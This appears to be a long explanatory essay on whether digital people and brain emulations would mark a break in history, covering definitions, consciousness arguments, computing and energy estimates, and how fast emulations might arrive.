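# Would digital people living in virtual worlds be a discontinuous change for society?

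## What are digital people, and what would count as a break in history?

Digital people are hypothetical beings with human-like minds that run as software on computers. They would live in simulated surroundings, but could also sense and act in the physical world through cameras, microphones and robot bodies. Nobody has built one, and nobody yet knows how. Economists, philosophers and forecasters have studied the idea seriously because software, unlike a person, can be copied many times, run fast or slow, and be stored for a century without ageing. Some of these writers conclude that a society of digital people would differ from the present one as sharply as industrial society differs from a farming village, while others expect a much smaller change.

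Writers on this subject use its terms loosely, so a few definitions help. A *digital mind* is any computer system with a mind in some sense. Some writers require subjective experience, while others require only traits that an observer can check, such as agency and personality. A *digital person* is a digital mind with roughly the abilities and inner life of a human being, whatever its origin. In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, Holden Karnofsky, who wrote a series of essays on the subject in 2021, requires that digital people have moral value and rights like those of other people, and skill and ingenuity at least equal to those of people today. An *emulation*, or *em*, is a digital person made by scanning a particular human brain and running a model of it. Many writers call this an *upload* instead. The *virtual environment* is the simulated surroundings whose sights, sounds and other signals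 a digital person receives. Karnofsky suggests that a plain room with a simulated screen and keyboard would be enough for most office work.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, take the word "emulation" from computer science and distinguish it from "simulation". Suppose a system has a state x that changes by a rule f, given inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if the same inputs yield the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if the inner rule is also the same, F = f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. A program that looked up a woman's every answer in a list would simulate her, but an emulation would have to reach those answers by the steps her brain takes. Taken strictly, this definition rules out emulating a brain, because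 even three neurons can behave chaotically, and a chaotic system and its copy drift apart after the smallest initial difference. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. Such an emulation would behave in a way its original might have, though not exactly as the original would have.

### Copying, speed, storage and control

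Digital people would differ from everyone who has lived so far in four ways, and the arguments about growth, wages, politics and daily life each depend on at least one of them.

The most important feature of digital people is that they can be copied. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) describes how a machine could read the state of one digital brain and write it into new hardware while the original keeps running. The two minds start out identical, then diverge as their experiences differ. The copy needs no childhood or training, so a copy of a contract lawyer, to use Hanson's example, can draft contracts on the day it begins.

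Speed is how fast a digital mind runs relative to a human brain. Hanson (2016) estimates in *The Age of Em* that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, probably across a range from a millionth to a million times the human rate. A budget that runs one em at speed 1,000 would therefore run about a thousand ems at human speed. The fast em experiences a thousand years in one calendar year, but signal delays limit how far away it can comfortably interact with others. If a human reaction takes a tenth of a second, the same reaction at speed 1,000 takes a ten-thousandth of a second, in which light can travel 15 kilometres and back. This fits Hanson's figure of 15 kilometres as the greatest distance at which two such ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality.

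Because the whole mind is a file, it can also be stored. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of time as they experience it, so an em whose hardware was destroyed would lose a few minutes of memory. A retired em could run very slowly for very little money. Storage and copying together also make it possible to create a short-lived copy that does one task and then ends, goes into the archive or retires.

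Control of surroundings is a property of the virtual world a digital person lives in. Programmers would generate every signal that reaches that person. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)* concludes that a well-meaning programmer could abolish hunger, disease and assault, since the signals a punch would produce need never be sent, but that a malicious one would have almost unlimited power over the inhabitants. Hanson noted a limit to this control in 1994. A world for leisure can be anything its users like, but a world for work has to reflect the facts the work is about.

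### A short history of the idea

Science fiction explored mind transfer well before researchers did. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec began to treat it as an engineering possibility, and he also charted the growth of computing power. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, relied on that trend when he predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He listed four routes to it, none of them uploading: computers that "wake up", networks that do the same, intimate links between people and machines, and improvements to human biology.

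Hanson's paper appeared the next year, and both Moravec and Vinge had commented on drafts. It supposes that artificial intelligence is hard, so that computers reach the power of a human brain well before anyone can program them to think like one. A brain might still run on a computer, much as a programmer who knows the programming language can move software to a new machine without understanding what it does. The builders would need good models of small units such as synapses and cells, and a map of the connections between them, but not a theory of thought. Hanson argued that once such uploads could earn wages, investors would pay to create them in quantity, and a sharp transition would follow.

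Sandberg and Bostrom examined the engineering of brain emulation. Their roadmap, which grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford, covers scanning brains, interpreting the scans, modeling neurons, and simulating a body and its surroundings. They call brain emulation a "theoretical technology" that is vulnerable to hand-waving, and they ask its advocates to list their uncertainties along with experiments that would reduce them.

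In his non-fiction book *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that emulations have become cheap, then applies standard results from physics, economics and the other social sciences to work out what cities, firms, marriages and laws would be like. Where he needs a number, he takes the most likely value or one simple enough to reason with, and he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. The resulting scenario is detailed and consistent, but it could still be wrong. A long series of steps can be unlikely as a whole even if each step is likely, and a world that regulated copying firmly would differ from his scenario from the start.

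Karnofsky drew much of his picture from the book, but in Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Intro)* he calls it overly specific in many places and doubts that a real society of digital people would have much in common with the one it describes. He also reverses Hanson's order of events. He thinks neuroscience alone is nowhere near producing digital people, but that they could come within decades, mainly because advanced artificial intelligence might arrive first and speed up all of science.

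### Three senses of "singularity" and three tests of a break

Much of this literature uses the word "singularity", which has at least three meanings. The first is an intelligence explosion. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than the cleverest human at everything would also be better at designing machines, so its successors would be better still, and intelligence would increase rapidly. Chalmers (2010) uses the word in this sense in *The Singularity*. Vinge agrees that superhuman intelligence is essential, but he also means a point at which existing models of the world become useless and prediction fails. Economists can mean simply a jump from one rate of growth to a much higher one.

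Digital people might cause a jump in growth without runaway intelligence or a failure of prediction. An em is no cleverer than its original. Vinge calls a human-level mind on a fast clock only "weakly superhuman", and asks whether a thousand years of life as a dog would add up to any human insight. Hanson argued in 1994 that uploads are an exception to the usual difficulty of predicting the future, because so fundamental a transition would have some clear consequences whatever else had changed by then.

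Runaway intelligence is a possible cause of upheaval and tells us little about how to recognise one. The horizon and the growth jump are more useful, and a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, which Vinge quotes at second hand, suggests something further to look for. Von Neumann spoke of a point "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Human affairs run on institutions, and institutions make assumptions about what a person is. A change may then count as a break in any of three ways:

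1. The growth rate jumps. World output now doubles every few decades; at 30 per cent a year, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, it would double in under three years.
2. Old regularities, in wages or population for instance, stop predicting what happens.
3. Institutions fail because they assume that nobody can copy a person.

The list is a working distinction adopted here, and none of the writers above sets it out in this form.

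The industrial revolution shows that the tests can give different results. It passes the first on the scale of whole eras, since by Hanson's account industry has grown faster than farming did, and farming grew faster than foraging. It also passes the second in one large respect. Most people before industry earned little more than subsistence, and that pattern ended when wealth per head began a lasting rise. But it fails the third. Factories put old institutions under great strain, but a mill worker was still one person in one place with one life to lose, and the law of contract, marriage and inheritance could still be based on that fact.

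A small population of digital people would give the opposite result. Suppose tens of thousands of volunteers were scanned and strict laws stopped them from copying themselves further. World output would hardly change, but courts would soon have to decide which copies to punish when one of them commits a crime, a question Hanson raised in 1994. Someone would also have to decide how many votes to give a clan, meaning all the copies descended from one original person.

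The second test is the hardest to apply, because the answer depends on which regularities one lists and how far back the list starts. Hanson expects em wages to fall close to subsistence, which would break with the industrial era but return to the pattern of the farming era. His method also assumes that supply and demand will keep working as they do now.

The main positions differ over which tests digital people would pass. Hanson expects growth to jump until the economy doubles every few weeks, while recognisably human minds go on working, marrying and competing for status. Karnofsky also expects such a jump, along with a social science that can experiment on copies, surroundings that can be completely controlled, and lock-in, where a regime or a set of values becomes extremely hard to change. Sceptics of explosive growth think some inputs, such as energy or physical experiments, cannot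 multiply as fast as software and would limit output however abundant labour became. Those who expect demand to determine the speed of growth ask who would pay for all the copies. The philosopher Robert Long, in Experience Machines' *Digital people*, doubts that human-like minds would find much work if capable artificial intelligence could already do it.

### Behaviour, consciousness and the biology of neurons

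The economic argument requires only that digital people behave like humans. A client who hires a digital lawyer pays for contracts, which are just as useful whether or not the lawyer felt anything while drafting them. Hanson observes that an upload must act as if it feels, because it must act like the original brain. Karnofsky adds that unconscious duplicates would be just as productive, would teach researchers just as much about human behaviour, and would still believe themselves conscious and pursue what they cared about. The moral argument, including both the case for rights and the hope of a vast population of good lives, depends on whether digital people are conscious. If a digital person touches a hot virtual stove and cries out, that is bad for them only if they feel pain. Karnofsky grants that a world could even contain highly capable systems that feel nothing alongside conscious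 beings with few skills.

Whether an upload would be the same person as the original is a separate question, which mainly affects who would volunteer. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines that Dave is scanned without damage to his brain. The biological original, BioDave, keeps his house and friends, while the upload, DigiDave, seems to be only a copy. If so, it is hard to see why destroying the brain would make DigiDave the same person as Dave. Chalmers leans toward the optimistic view that people could survive uploading, but says he would hesitate before a destructive scan. Such hesitation need not matter much for the economics, since a few willing originals could supply any number of copies.

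Chalmers is more confident about consciousness itself. He supposes that engineers replace a patient's brain piece by piece, and that each new piece responds to every input exactly as the old one did. Her behaviour then cannot change, so if she called herself conscious at the start, she will still do so at the end. Her experience must have vanished at a single replacement, faded over many, or stayed. Sudden loss is hard to believe, because the piece responsible could be divided into ten smaller ones and replaced in steps, and this could be repeated until all of her consciousness depended on a single neuron or less. Gradual fading is almost as hard to believe, because at some point she would be seeing in black and white, say, while reporting vivid colour and believing her report. So experience most plausibly stays, and Chalmers infers that it depends on how the parts are organised, not on what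 they are made of. He concedes that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but he thinks simulated consciousness would be real consciousness, just as a simulated computer is a computer.

This argument assumes that a device could do everything a neuron does. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith denies this. In a talk that Long quotes, he points out that neurons are living cells which, besides firing, take part in the diffusion of small molecules, respond to blood flow, and change with whatever affects the genes inside them. He argues that a patient whose neurons were replaced with silicon switches would behave more and more differently, so the puzzle about unchanged behaviour would never arise. His *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* argues that the usual silicon candidates "will not do the same things". For example, living tissue changes its own responses just by operating, whereas engineers design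 computers to change as little as possible with use. The paper does not claim that the right functions in the wrong material would fail to count. Karnofsky expects most philosophers who think the mind is physical to agree with him, but this objection relies only on physical facts about cells.

Long accepts much of Godfrey-Smith's argument but notes that an em need not be made by replacing neurons one at a time inside a skull. A computer could simulate the cells, blood flow and chemistry in as much detail as necessary, which Godfrey-Smith himself allows is possible in principle. But Chalmers's argument relies on a gradual path from brain to program, so it no longer applies. Long turns instead to another of Karnofsky's arguments. A perfect digital copy of Karnofsky, reasoning as he does from the same facts, would conclude that it was conscious, so the original would need grounds for trusting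 his own conclusion and rejecting the copy's. Long finds this persuasive. A biological theorist can reply that the original's grounds are the experience itself, and that the copy would say the same words without it. The two sides still disagree about whether a simulated metabolism does what a real one does or only represents it, as simulated rain represents rain without making anything wet, and no experiment now in view would settle the question.

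In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, a 2026 draft, Pober and Schwitzgebel concede to Godfrey-Smith and his allies that a system made of a different material is unlikely to duplicate human cognitive function exactly, and so is unlikely to have human-like consciousness. But they deny that this is evidence against other kinds of consciousness in other kinds of system. The concession is a bigger problem for digital people, who are defined by their likeness to us, than for digital minds less like ours.

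The biology also affects the economics. If gene regulation and blood flow shape what people do as well as what they feel, an em that leaves them out will be a poor copy of the worker whose brain was scanned. Including them will take more computing power, perhaps much more, as Long suspects.

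## How many digital people could the world's computers run?

Every process that a model of the brain has to include makes each digital person more expensive to run. That expense matters because the case for an enormous population rests on the premise that only computing resources would limit it. If the premise holds, the number of digital people running at any moment is

N = (C × f) / (c × s)

where C is the world's computing power in operations (basic steps of arithmetic) a second, f is the share of it that runs digital people, c is the computing power one person needs at human speed, and s is speed. Because speed appears in the formula, a given stock of computers fixes only the total amount of experience, which many slow minds or a few fast ones could share.

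### Computing power per person

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to simulate a whole human brain at human speed, at different levels of detail. A model in which neurons only receive and send spikes, the brief electrical pulses that nerve cells use as signals, would take about 10^18 operations a second. Following the electrical state of each small stretch of a neuron's branches would take about 10^22. Adding the chemicals that cells make and consume raises the figure to about 10^25, and tracking single molecules raises it to about 10^43. In an informal poll at their Oxford workshop, participants roughly agreed that the necessary detail lies somewhere among the first three levels, which still leaves the required computing power uncertain by a factor of ten million.

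Other estimates start from what a brain can do. In the FAQ on Cold Takes, Karnofsky relies on a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith, whose best guess was that about 10^15 operations a second would reproduce the brain's responses to its inputs. A simple calculation also gives 10^15, if 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, each carry about one signal a second and each signal takes ten operations to model. Karnofsky gives the report's high-end estimate as 10^22. At the prices he used in 2021, a computer for one person would have cost about $100,000 on the best guess and $1 trillion on the high-end estimate.

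The computing power needed for each digital person could also be lower. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, points out that much of the brain runs the body and coordinates movement, and that people born with only one cerebral hemisphere can function normally. He suggests that the parts a mind needs might take only 10^13 or 10^14 operations a second.

These figures apply to somewhat different kinds of digital people. A digital person designed from scratch needs human abilities, for which 10^15 may be enough. An em also has to keep one particular person's memories, habits and temperament, and the brain may store some of these in details that a design from scratch would leave out. If Godfrey-Smith is right about how much the chemistry of neurons matters, ems could need thousands or millions of times more computing power than other digital people of equal ability.

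### The answer for today's chips

The world's AI chips have a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100 equivalents, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the estimate to January 2026. The H100, made by Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Its rating in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* works out at about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the kind Epoch AI counts. The total capacity, C, is therefore about 3 × 10^22 operations a second.

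If all of these chips ran digital people at human speed (f = 1 and s = 1), they could run 30 million people at 10^15 operations a second per person, or three people at 10^22.

Even the larger answer is generous, because it requires every other AI service in the world to stop, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that chips in use can fall short of their specifications. A thousandth of the stock could run 30,000 digital people on the best guess of the computing power each needs, and none on the high estimate. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the stock's growth at 2.6 times in a year, and at that rate the industry would need about 17 years to make up a ten-million-fold difference in computing power per person.

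### Memory, electricity and heat

The formula leaves out memory, which a digital mind needs however fast it runs. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses need 100 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so one person would fill about 1,250 of them, and the January 2026 stock could hold about 12,000 people instead of 30 million. Sandberg and Bostrom's memory estimate for a spiking model is about a hundred times larger, which would leave room for about 120 people.

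Bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of memory, also limits how fast digital people could run. Based on arithmetic speed alone, 1,250 chips could run one person of the 10^15 kind at 2,500 times human speed. But an H100 can read through its whole memory only about 40 times a second. If the model has to read every synapse once for each second of experience, the same chips could run that person at no more than about 40 times human speed. Present hardware would therefore be better suited to running a few people fast than many people at human speed.

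Neither constraint has to be permanent. Epoch AI's index of capacity for running AI agents, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6 times in a year, much faster than raw computing power. Copying could also save memory. Two copies of one lawyer would start with identical synapses, so a computer could store the common part once and record the differences separately. AI companies already save memory in a similar way when one model serves many users. The saving would shrink as the copies lived apart and learned different things.

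Electricity use is easier to estimate, because large fleets of chips already exist. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of power and the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent. That is more than the chip itself draws, because servers, networks and buildings need power too. Epoch AI reckons that a data centre uses roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat, which the cooling system must remove.

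A digital person who needs 10^15 operations a second would occupy half an H100 and draw about 560 watts, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain. At 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, the average price Shiller uses, the electricity would cost about $1,000 a year. This matters for wages because no digital worker could earn less than their running costs for long. At 10^22 operations a second, the electricity would cost about $10 billion a year. The table below applies the same arithmetic to several levels of detail, again assuming that digital people had all the chips that existed in January 2026 and that memory was not a limit.

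| What the model includes | Operations a second | People at human speed | Power per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain function, on Carlsmith's best guess | 10^15 | 30 million | 560 watts |
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 30,000 | 560 kilowatts |
| Electrical state of each neuron's branches | 10^22 | 3 | 5.6 gigawatts |
| Cell chemistry as well | 10^25 | 0 | 5.6 terawatts |

The last figure is more than the world's electricity supply, which averages about 3.4 terawatts. At 560 watts each, that supply could run about six billion digital people on present hardware if nobody else used any, which is fewer than the number of humans now alive. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the present draw of all AI computing at tens of gigawatts, around 1 per cent of the world's supply. But Shiller says energy efficiency improves by about 40 per cent a year, and ten years at that rate would cut the power needed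 to run a digital person from 560 watts to the 20 watts a human brain uses.

### Counting digital minds by use

All these calculations assume that someone wants to run as many digital people as the computers can hold. Shiller, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, instead asks how many digital minds people would choose to build by 2050, and then whether there will be enough chips to run them.

He defines digital minds as AI systems with certain observable traits, and leaves open whether they feel anything. The five traits are consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the capacity to learn and grow, and general intelligence. A system need not have them all. Each trait scores 1, 2 or 3, and the square of the total, divided by 225, gives a "mindedness" score between 0 and 1. A robot pet scores 0.87, while an AI that does office work for a company scores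 0.36, because an employer may have no use for a personality. His totals therefore include many things that nobody would call a digital person.

Shiller estimates demand separately for each possible use, including virtual friends, tutors, assistants, employees, researchers, household robots, military drones and characters in games. For each, he estimates when a good enough product will appear, how many customters might want it, how fast they will adopt it, where adoption will level off, and what fraction of the products will count as minds. Every estimate is a range, and a computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges to produce a spread of outcomes. For example, he puts the chance that no adequate robot pet ever appears at 50 per cent. If one does appear, he estimates that it will arrive between about 2028 and 2032, that 0.25 to 2 per cent of likely customers will buy one at first,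 and that adoption will level off at 10 to 30 per cent.

In Shiller's moderate scenario, computing power per dollar doubles three times in eight years and once more in the following five, while chip production rises tenfold by 2032. Total capacity then levels off at about 3 × 10^25 operations a second by 2050. He thinks digital minds will most plausibly get between 0.001 and 0.1 per cent of it. To estimate how many minds that could run, he uses several figures for the computation each mind needs, including Carlsmith's for the brain and one based on Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023. That model has seven billion parameters, each of which takes about two operations per token, or fragment of a word, so producing a hundred tokens a second takes about 1.4 × 10^12 operations a second, roughly a seven-hundredth of the figure for a brain.

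| Year | Demand, median | Demand, mean | Demand, upper estimate | Supply, small language model | Supply, human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 62,000 |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion | 532 million | 745,000 |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion | 2.3 billion | 3.3 million |

Both supply columns use the moderate scenario and a share of 0.01 per cent. Shiller concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. But his median for 2030 is below five million and reaches the hundreds of millions only around 2035. The upper estimate adds the 97.5th percentiles for every use, as if all of them succeeded at once.

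The gap between the median and the mean comes from a few uses that will probably stay small but could become enormous. Shiller's median estimate for virtual employees in 2050 is zero, because companies may well use specialised tools with no lasting identity for office work, but his mean is over a billion. His closest category to ems is the "avatar", a replica of someone who has died, made either by uploading or by training a model on records of the person's life. His median for avatars in 2050 is also zero, and his mean is about 344,000. He also has a category of "simulants", who live their own lives in virtual worlds for entertainment, art or research. Simulants could become the largest group, but he calls them highly speculative because they meet no obvious need.

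Shiller's main finding is that computing power is unlikely to be the hard limit on the number of digital people. People have limited time for friends and tutors, and a virtual friend who is active for six hours a week leaves the chips free for the rest of the week. If demand exceeded supply, buyers would pay for more chips.

The finding does not depend on his choice of a small language model. Running the median population of 2050 at the scale of a human brain, with everyone awake at once, would take about 1.3 × 10^24 operations a second. This is about 4 per cent of the capacity in his moderate scenario, which is a large share but feasible. But at 10^22 operations a second each, the same population would need about 400,000 times the moderate capacity, and more than 4,000 times the capacity in his most optimistic scenario. Computing power would therefore be a hard limit if ems need that much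 detail.

### Who decides how many to run?

Shiller's forecast assumes that people will build digital minds to serve existing human needs, so the minds in his model exist only because human customers want them. His result on the lower estimates of the computing power each mind needs therefore does not refute the premise that computing resources would set the size of the population. Shiller also discusses "free agents", which pursue goals of their own, and remarks that without regulation some of them might reproduce and become very numerous, but his model does not capture that possibility.

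Digital people who could copy themselves would add to the demand for digital people. In Karnofsky's example of how such a society might begin, they earn money, pay for their own servers, and buy long contracts for any copies or children they want. Many of them work on cheaper ways to run digital people, on building more computers, and on finding raw materials and energy. A human being needs only a few friends and one or two tutors, but a population that wants to grow and can pay its way has no similar limit on its demand. It would eventually expand until the next copy cost more, mostly in computing, than it could earn or its relatives would give.

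Humans might also want more than a few billion digital people. Shiller observes that uses such as research and planning have no clear ceiling, unlike companionship. If the AIs best at research turned out to be persons rather than tools, human employers might fill the data centres with them, even if no digital person chose to reproduce.

So the premise holds only under particular rules. Somebody has to choose the value of f in the formula, and at present that would mostly be a few companies. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Laws could restrict these companies or the digital people themselves. In Karnofsky's example, a new digital person must have a prepaid contract to run until at least a hundred years after the birth of the human they were copied from. Under a rule like that, the population could grow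 only as fast as its members saved for new contracts, even if many computers were idle.

### Limits in the long run

If nobody restricted copying, the first physical limit would be manufacturing. Shiller estimates that the best chips last five to eight years, so a digital population would have to keep replacing its hardware. In his most conservative scenario, chips never improve, factories never expand, and the stock of chips levels off at about 10^23 operations a second. At Carlsmith's figure, that would be enough for 100 million people if they used all of it. Running ten billion people on today's hardware would wear out around 770 million H100 equivalents a year, about fifty times the total stock in January 2026.

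Energy is the next limit, and on Earth getting rid of waste heat may be harder than supplying power. The planet absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. About two trillion digital people using 560 watts each would produce waste heat equal to 1 per cent of that, which would warm the planet by somewhat more than half a degree, before counting the response of clouds and ice. Solar power would ease the problem, because much of the sunlight it uses would have warmed the ground anyway.

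Better computers could run many more digital people. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. If each operation erased a thousand bits, a computer working at that limit could run a person who needed 10^15 operations a second on three milliwatts, far less than a brain uses. A person who needed 10^22 operations a second would take 30 kilowatts.

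Beyond Earth, the constraints are distance and construction time. Karnofsky expects digital people to be well suited to settling space, since they can live comfortably anywhere a computer can run and need no air, soil or gravity. They could not all live as one society, because light takes about three minutes to reach Mars even at its nearest, a delay that would feel like two days to someone running at 1,000 times human speed. The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, enough to run about eight million digital people for every human now alive, even with today's chips and at the high estimate of 5.6 gigawatts per digital person.

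## Would digital people arrive suddenly or gradually?

Physical limits cap the number of digital people but do not determine how fast that number would grow. Courts, employers and voters might adjust to a billion newcomers over forty years, but could hardly adjust to that many in one summer. For ems, the pace depends largely on the order in which three technologies mature: scanners that can record a brain in enough detail, models of brain cells that can turn the scan into a working simulation, and computers fast enough to run it. A digital person designed from scratch would not need a scan but would still need software and computers.

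### The last missing technology

The first em can't run until all three technologies are ready. If computers are the last to be ready, researchers will already have a scan and good cell models, and they will try them on the first machine that is big enough. The first em will therefore occupy one of the largest computers in the world, and the second will need another like it. After that, the number of ems will rise as hardware gets cheaper.

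If cell models are the last technology to arrive, computers will have kept improving while neuroscientists were stuck. When a model works, it may run on a machine that a small firm could afford, and millions of these machines may already exist, a situation called a hardware overhang. The effect would be the same if scanning came last, though Sandberg (2014) notes in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* that many emulations might then be copied from only a few brains.

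Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence. Several AI researchers had forecast that cheap computers would exceed the power of a human brain within a few decades, that the necessary software would follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore exist before 2060. Critics usually disputed the prediction about software. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg's summary of the talk, accepts much of their criticism. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 without a matching improvement in machine intelligence. Sandberg suspected that rare insights and slow experiments limited the pace of progress, and that 10,000 researchers could probably not do in one year what 1,000 do in ten.

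If the software for human-level AI is easy to write, we should expect it early, on a machine near the limit of what a project can afford, with growth at first no faster than hardware improves. People who think the software is hard should expect human-level AI late, when computers are plentiful, followed by a very sharp change. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a transition that was both late and smooth. He added that surplus computing power could also build up before emulation arrived, if neuroscience held it back.

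Brain emulations, however, could arrive both late and gradually. If a working model has to include cell chemistry, and computer prices halve every two years, affordable computing power could be the last requirement met, even if the neuroscience takes until 2060.

### Thirty-three years or a few days

If the computer for the first em costs $1 billion and the price halves every two years, it would take about 33 years to fall to $10,000. Buyers spending a steady $100 billion a year could add 100 ems in the first year, about 3,200 a year after a decade, 100,000 a year after two decades, and 10 million a year once the price reached $10,000. For the first twenty years an em would cost more than $1 million, which is roughly the price at which Sandberg thinks ems start to compete with human workers. Until then, laboratories and governments would be more interested in ems than employers would.

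With an overhang, that whole fall in price happens before the first em exists. The same $100 billion then buys machines for 10 million ems at once, and the ems only have to be copied onto them. A link carrying 100 gigabits a second can move an em's 100-terabyte file in a little over two hours. If every copy can itself be copied, the number of ems doubles in that time, and one em becomes 10 million in just over two days. A more detailed model might need a file a hundred times larger, and reaching 10 million would then take about seven months. The machines could already be in use for something else, as long as running ems is worth more to their owners.

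Customers would take longer to adopt digital people. In a 2008 debate with Carl Shulman, Hanson allowed months or years for regulators to approve brain emulations, sellers to learn how to market them, and employers to reorganise around them.

He also argued that the first case could move faster than chip prices suggest. The builders of the first em would include as much detail as they could, because their priority would be a mind that was clearly sane. Then they would simplify it, checking each time that it stayed sane. Hanson expected the first several factors of ten in savings to come easily and further savings to be hard to find. Three factors of ten would take the price from $1 billion to $1 million and skip twenty of the 33 years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who joined the debate, doubted that engineers could save so much without understanding the mind well enough to build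 one from scratch. Hanson replied that the first model would probably contain far more detail than necessary. Trial and error can remove surplus detail without any theory of thought, but nobody yet knows how much detail is surplus.

Shulman thought the builders might not need customers at all. Once an em engineer costs less to run than a human engineer earns, the project can staff itself with copies. He let s stand for the researcher-years spent so far on improving ems, h for the project's hardware, and e for the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

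ds/dt = h × e(s)

so each improvement in e adds to the workforce looking for the next one. If e rises in proportion to s, knowledge grows exponentially, and ten times the hardware cuts the doubling time to a tenth. If improvements become scarce quickly enough, progress slows despite the hardware. An overhang means a large h from the start. A project that took 1,000 engineers ten years would have used 10,000 researcher-years, and a million em engineers would put in the same amount of work in under four days.

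Sandberg's own point about researchers counts against this. A million people working for four days cannot replace a thousand working for ten years if each experiment has to wait for the one before. Running ems faster would help with thinking and software tests, since an em at 1,000 times human speed would do ten years of work in under four days. It would not speed up experiments on living tissue or the construction of a chip factory. So a burst of progress is most plausible in making ems cheaper to run, where the experiments are computer programs. Hanson objected instead that the gains would spread through the whole economy, because he expected rival projects to be at most about a year behind and secrets to leak. That would change who profits from an overhang more than how quickly ems multiply.

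### Which technology is likely to come last?

We can estimate rough dates from the price of computing. We start with Karnofsky's 2021 figure of $100,000 for a computer that performs 10^15 operations a second, scale it up to the more detailed models, and again assume that prices halve every two years.

| What the model includes | Operations a second | Computer for one person, 2021 | Price reaches $1 million |
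|---|---|---|---|
| Brain function, on Carlsmith's best guess | 10^15 | $100,000 | before 2021 |
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | $100 million | about 2034 |
| Electrical state of each neuron's branches | 10^22 | $1 trillion | about 2061 |
| Cell chemistry as well | 10^25 | $1 quadrillion | about 2081 |

Ems arrive gradually if scanners and cell models are ready before the date in the last column, because computers are then the last technology needed. If scanners and cell models are ready well after that date, there is an overhang of computing power, and ems could arrive suddenly. The prices cover only arithmetic, and the need for memory would make the dates later.

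Sandberg simulated 100,000 possible futures. Each combined a level of detail required to emulate a brain, a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a path for computer prices, and a start date within thirty years for serious work on scanning. Scanning then took about a decade on average, by analogy with mapping the human genome. The time needed for neuroscience varied far more, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Among the futures that produced a brain emulation, half did so by 2064.

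In Sandberg's model, computers were the last technology to arrive in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. When he used an older set of computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51 per cent of cases and computers in 32 per cent. The result is weak evidence about which technology will be last because it changes so much with the price data, and Sandberg says the model mostly combines his own guesses.

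In Sandberg's model, the number of ems (brain emulations) that $1 million could buy on the day they arrived depended on which technology came last. When computers came last, it bought at most one em, and sometimes only a thousandth of one. When scanning or neuroscience came last, it most often bought fewer than a thousand, but a long tail of results ran into the billions and beyond. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take that tail, and the assumed falls in computing prices behind it look generous. His median for 2100 implies that computing per dollar doubles about every 1.4 years, on average, from 2021 until the end of the century. Ems also tended to arrive later when computers came last, the reverse of the pattern he and Shulman had described for AI. He attributes this partly to his assumption that scanning research starts within thirty years.

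### The state of brain emulation

Laboratory evidence points more clearly to a shortage of data. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed progress since Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and found models "severely data-constrained". A companion summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), identifies the lack of better experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

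Part of the missing data is the connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. To make one, researchers preserve a brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, cost $16,500 a neuron. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs roughly $100 a neuron. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the cost is heading towards $1 a neuron by 2030, and the budget thresholds are $1 billion for a whole mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one.

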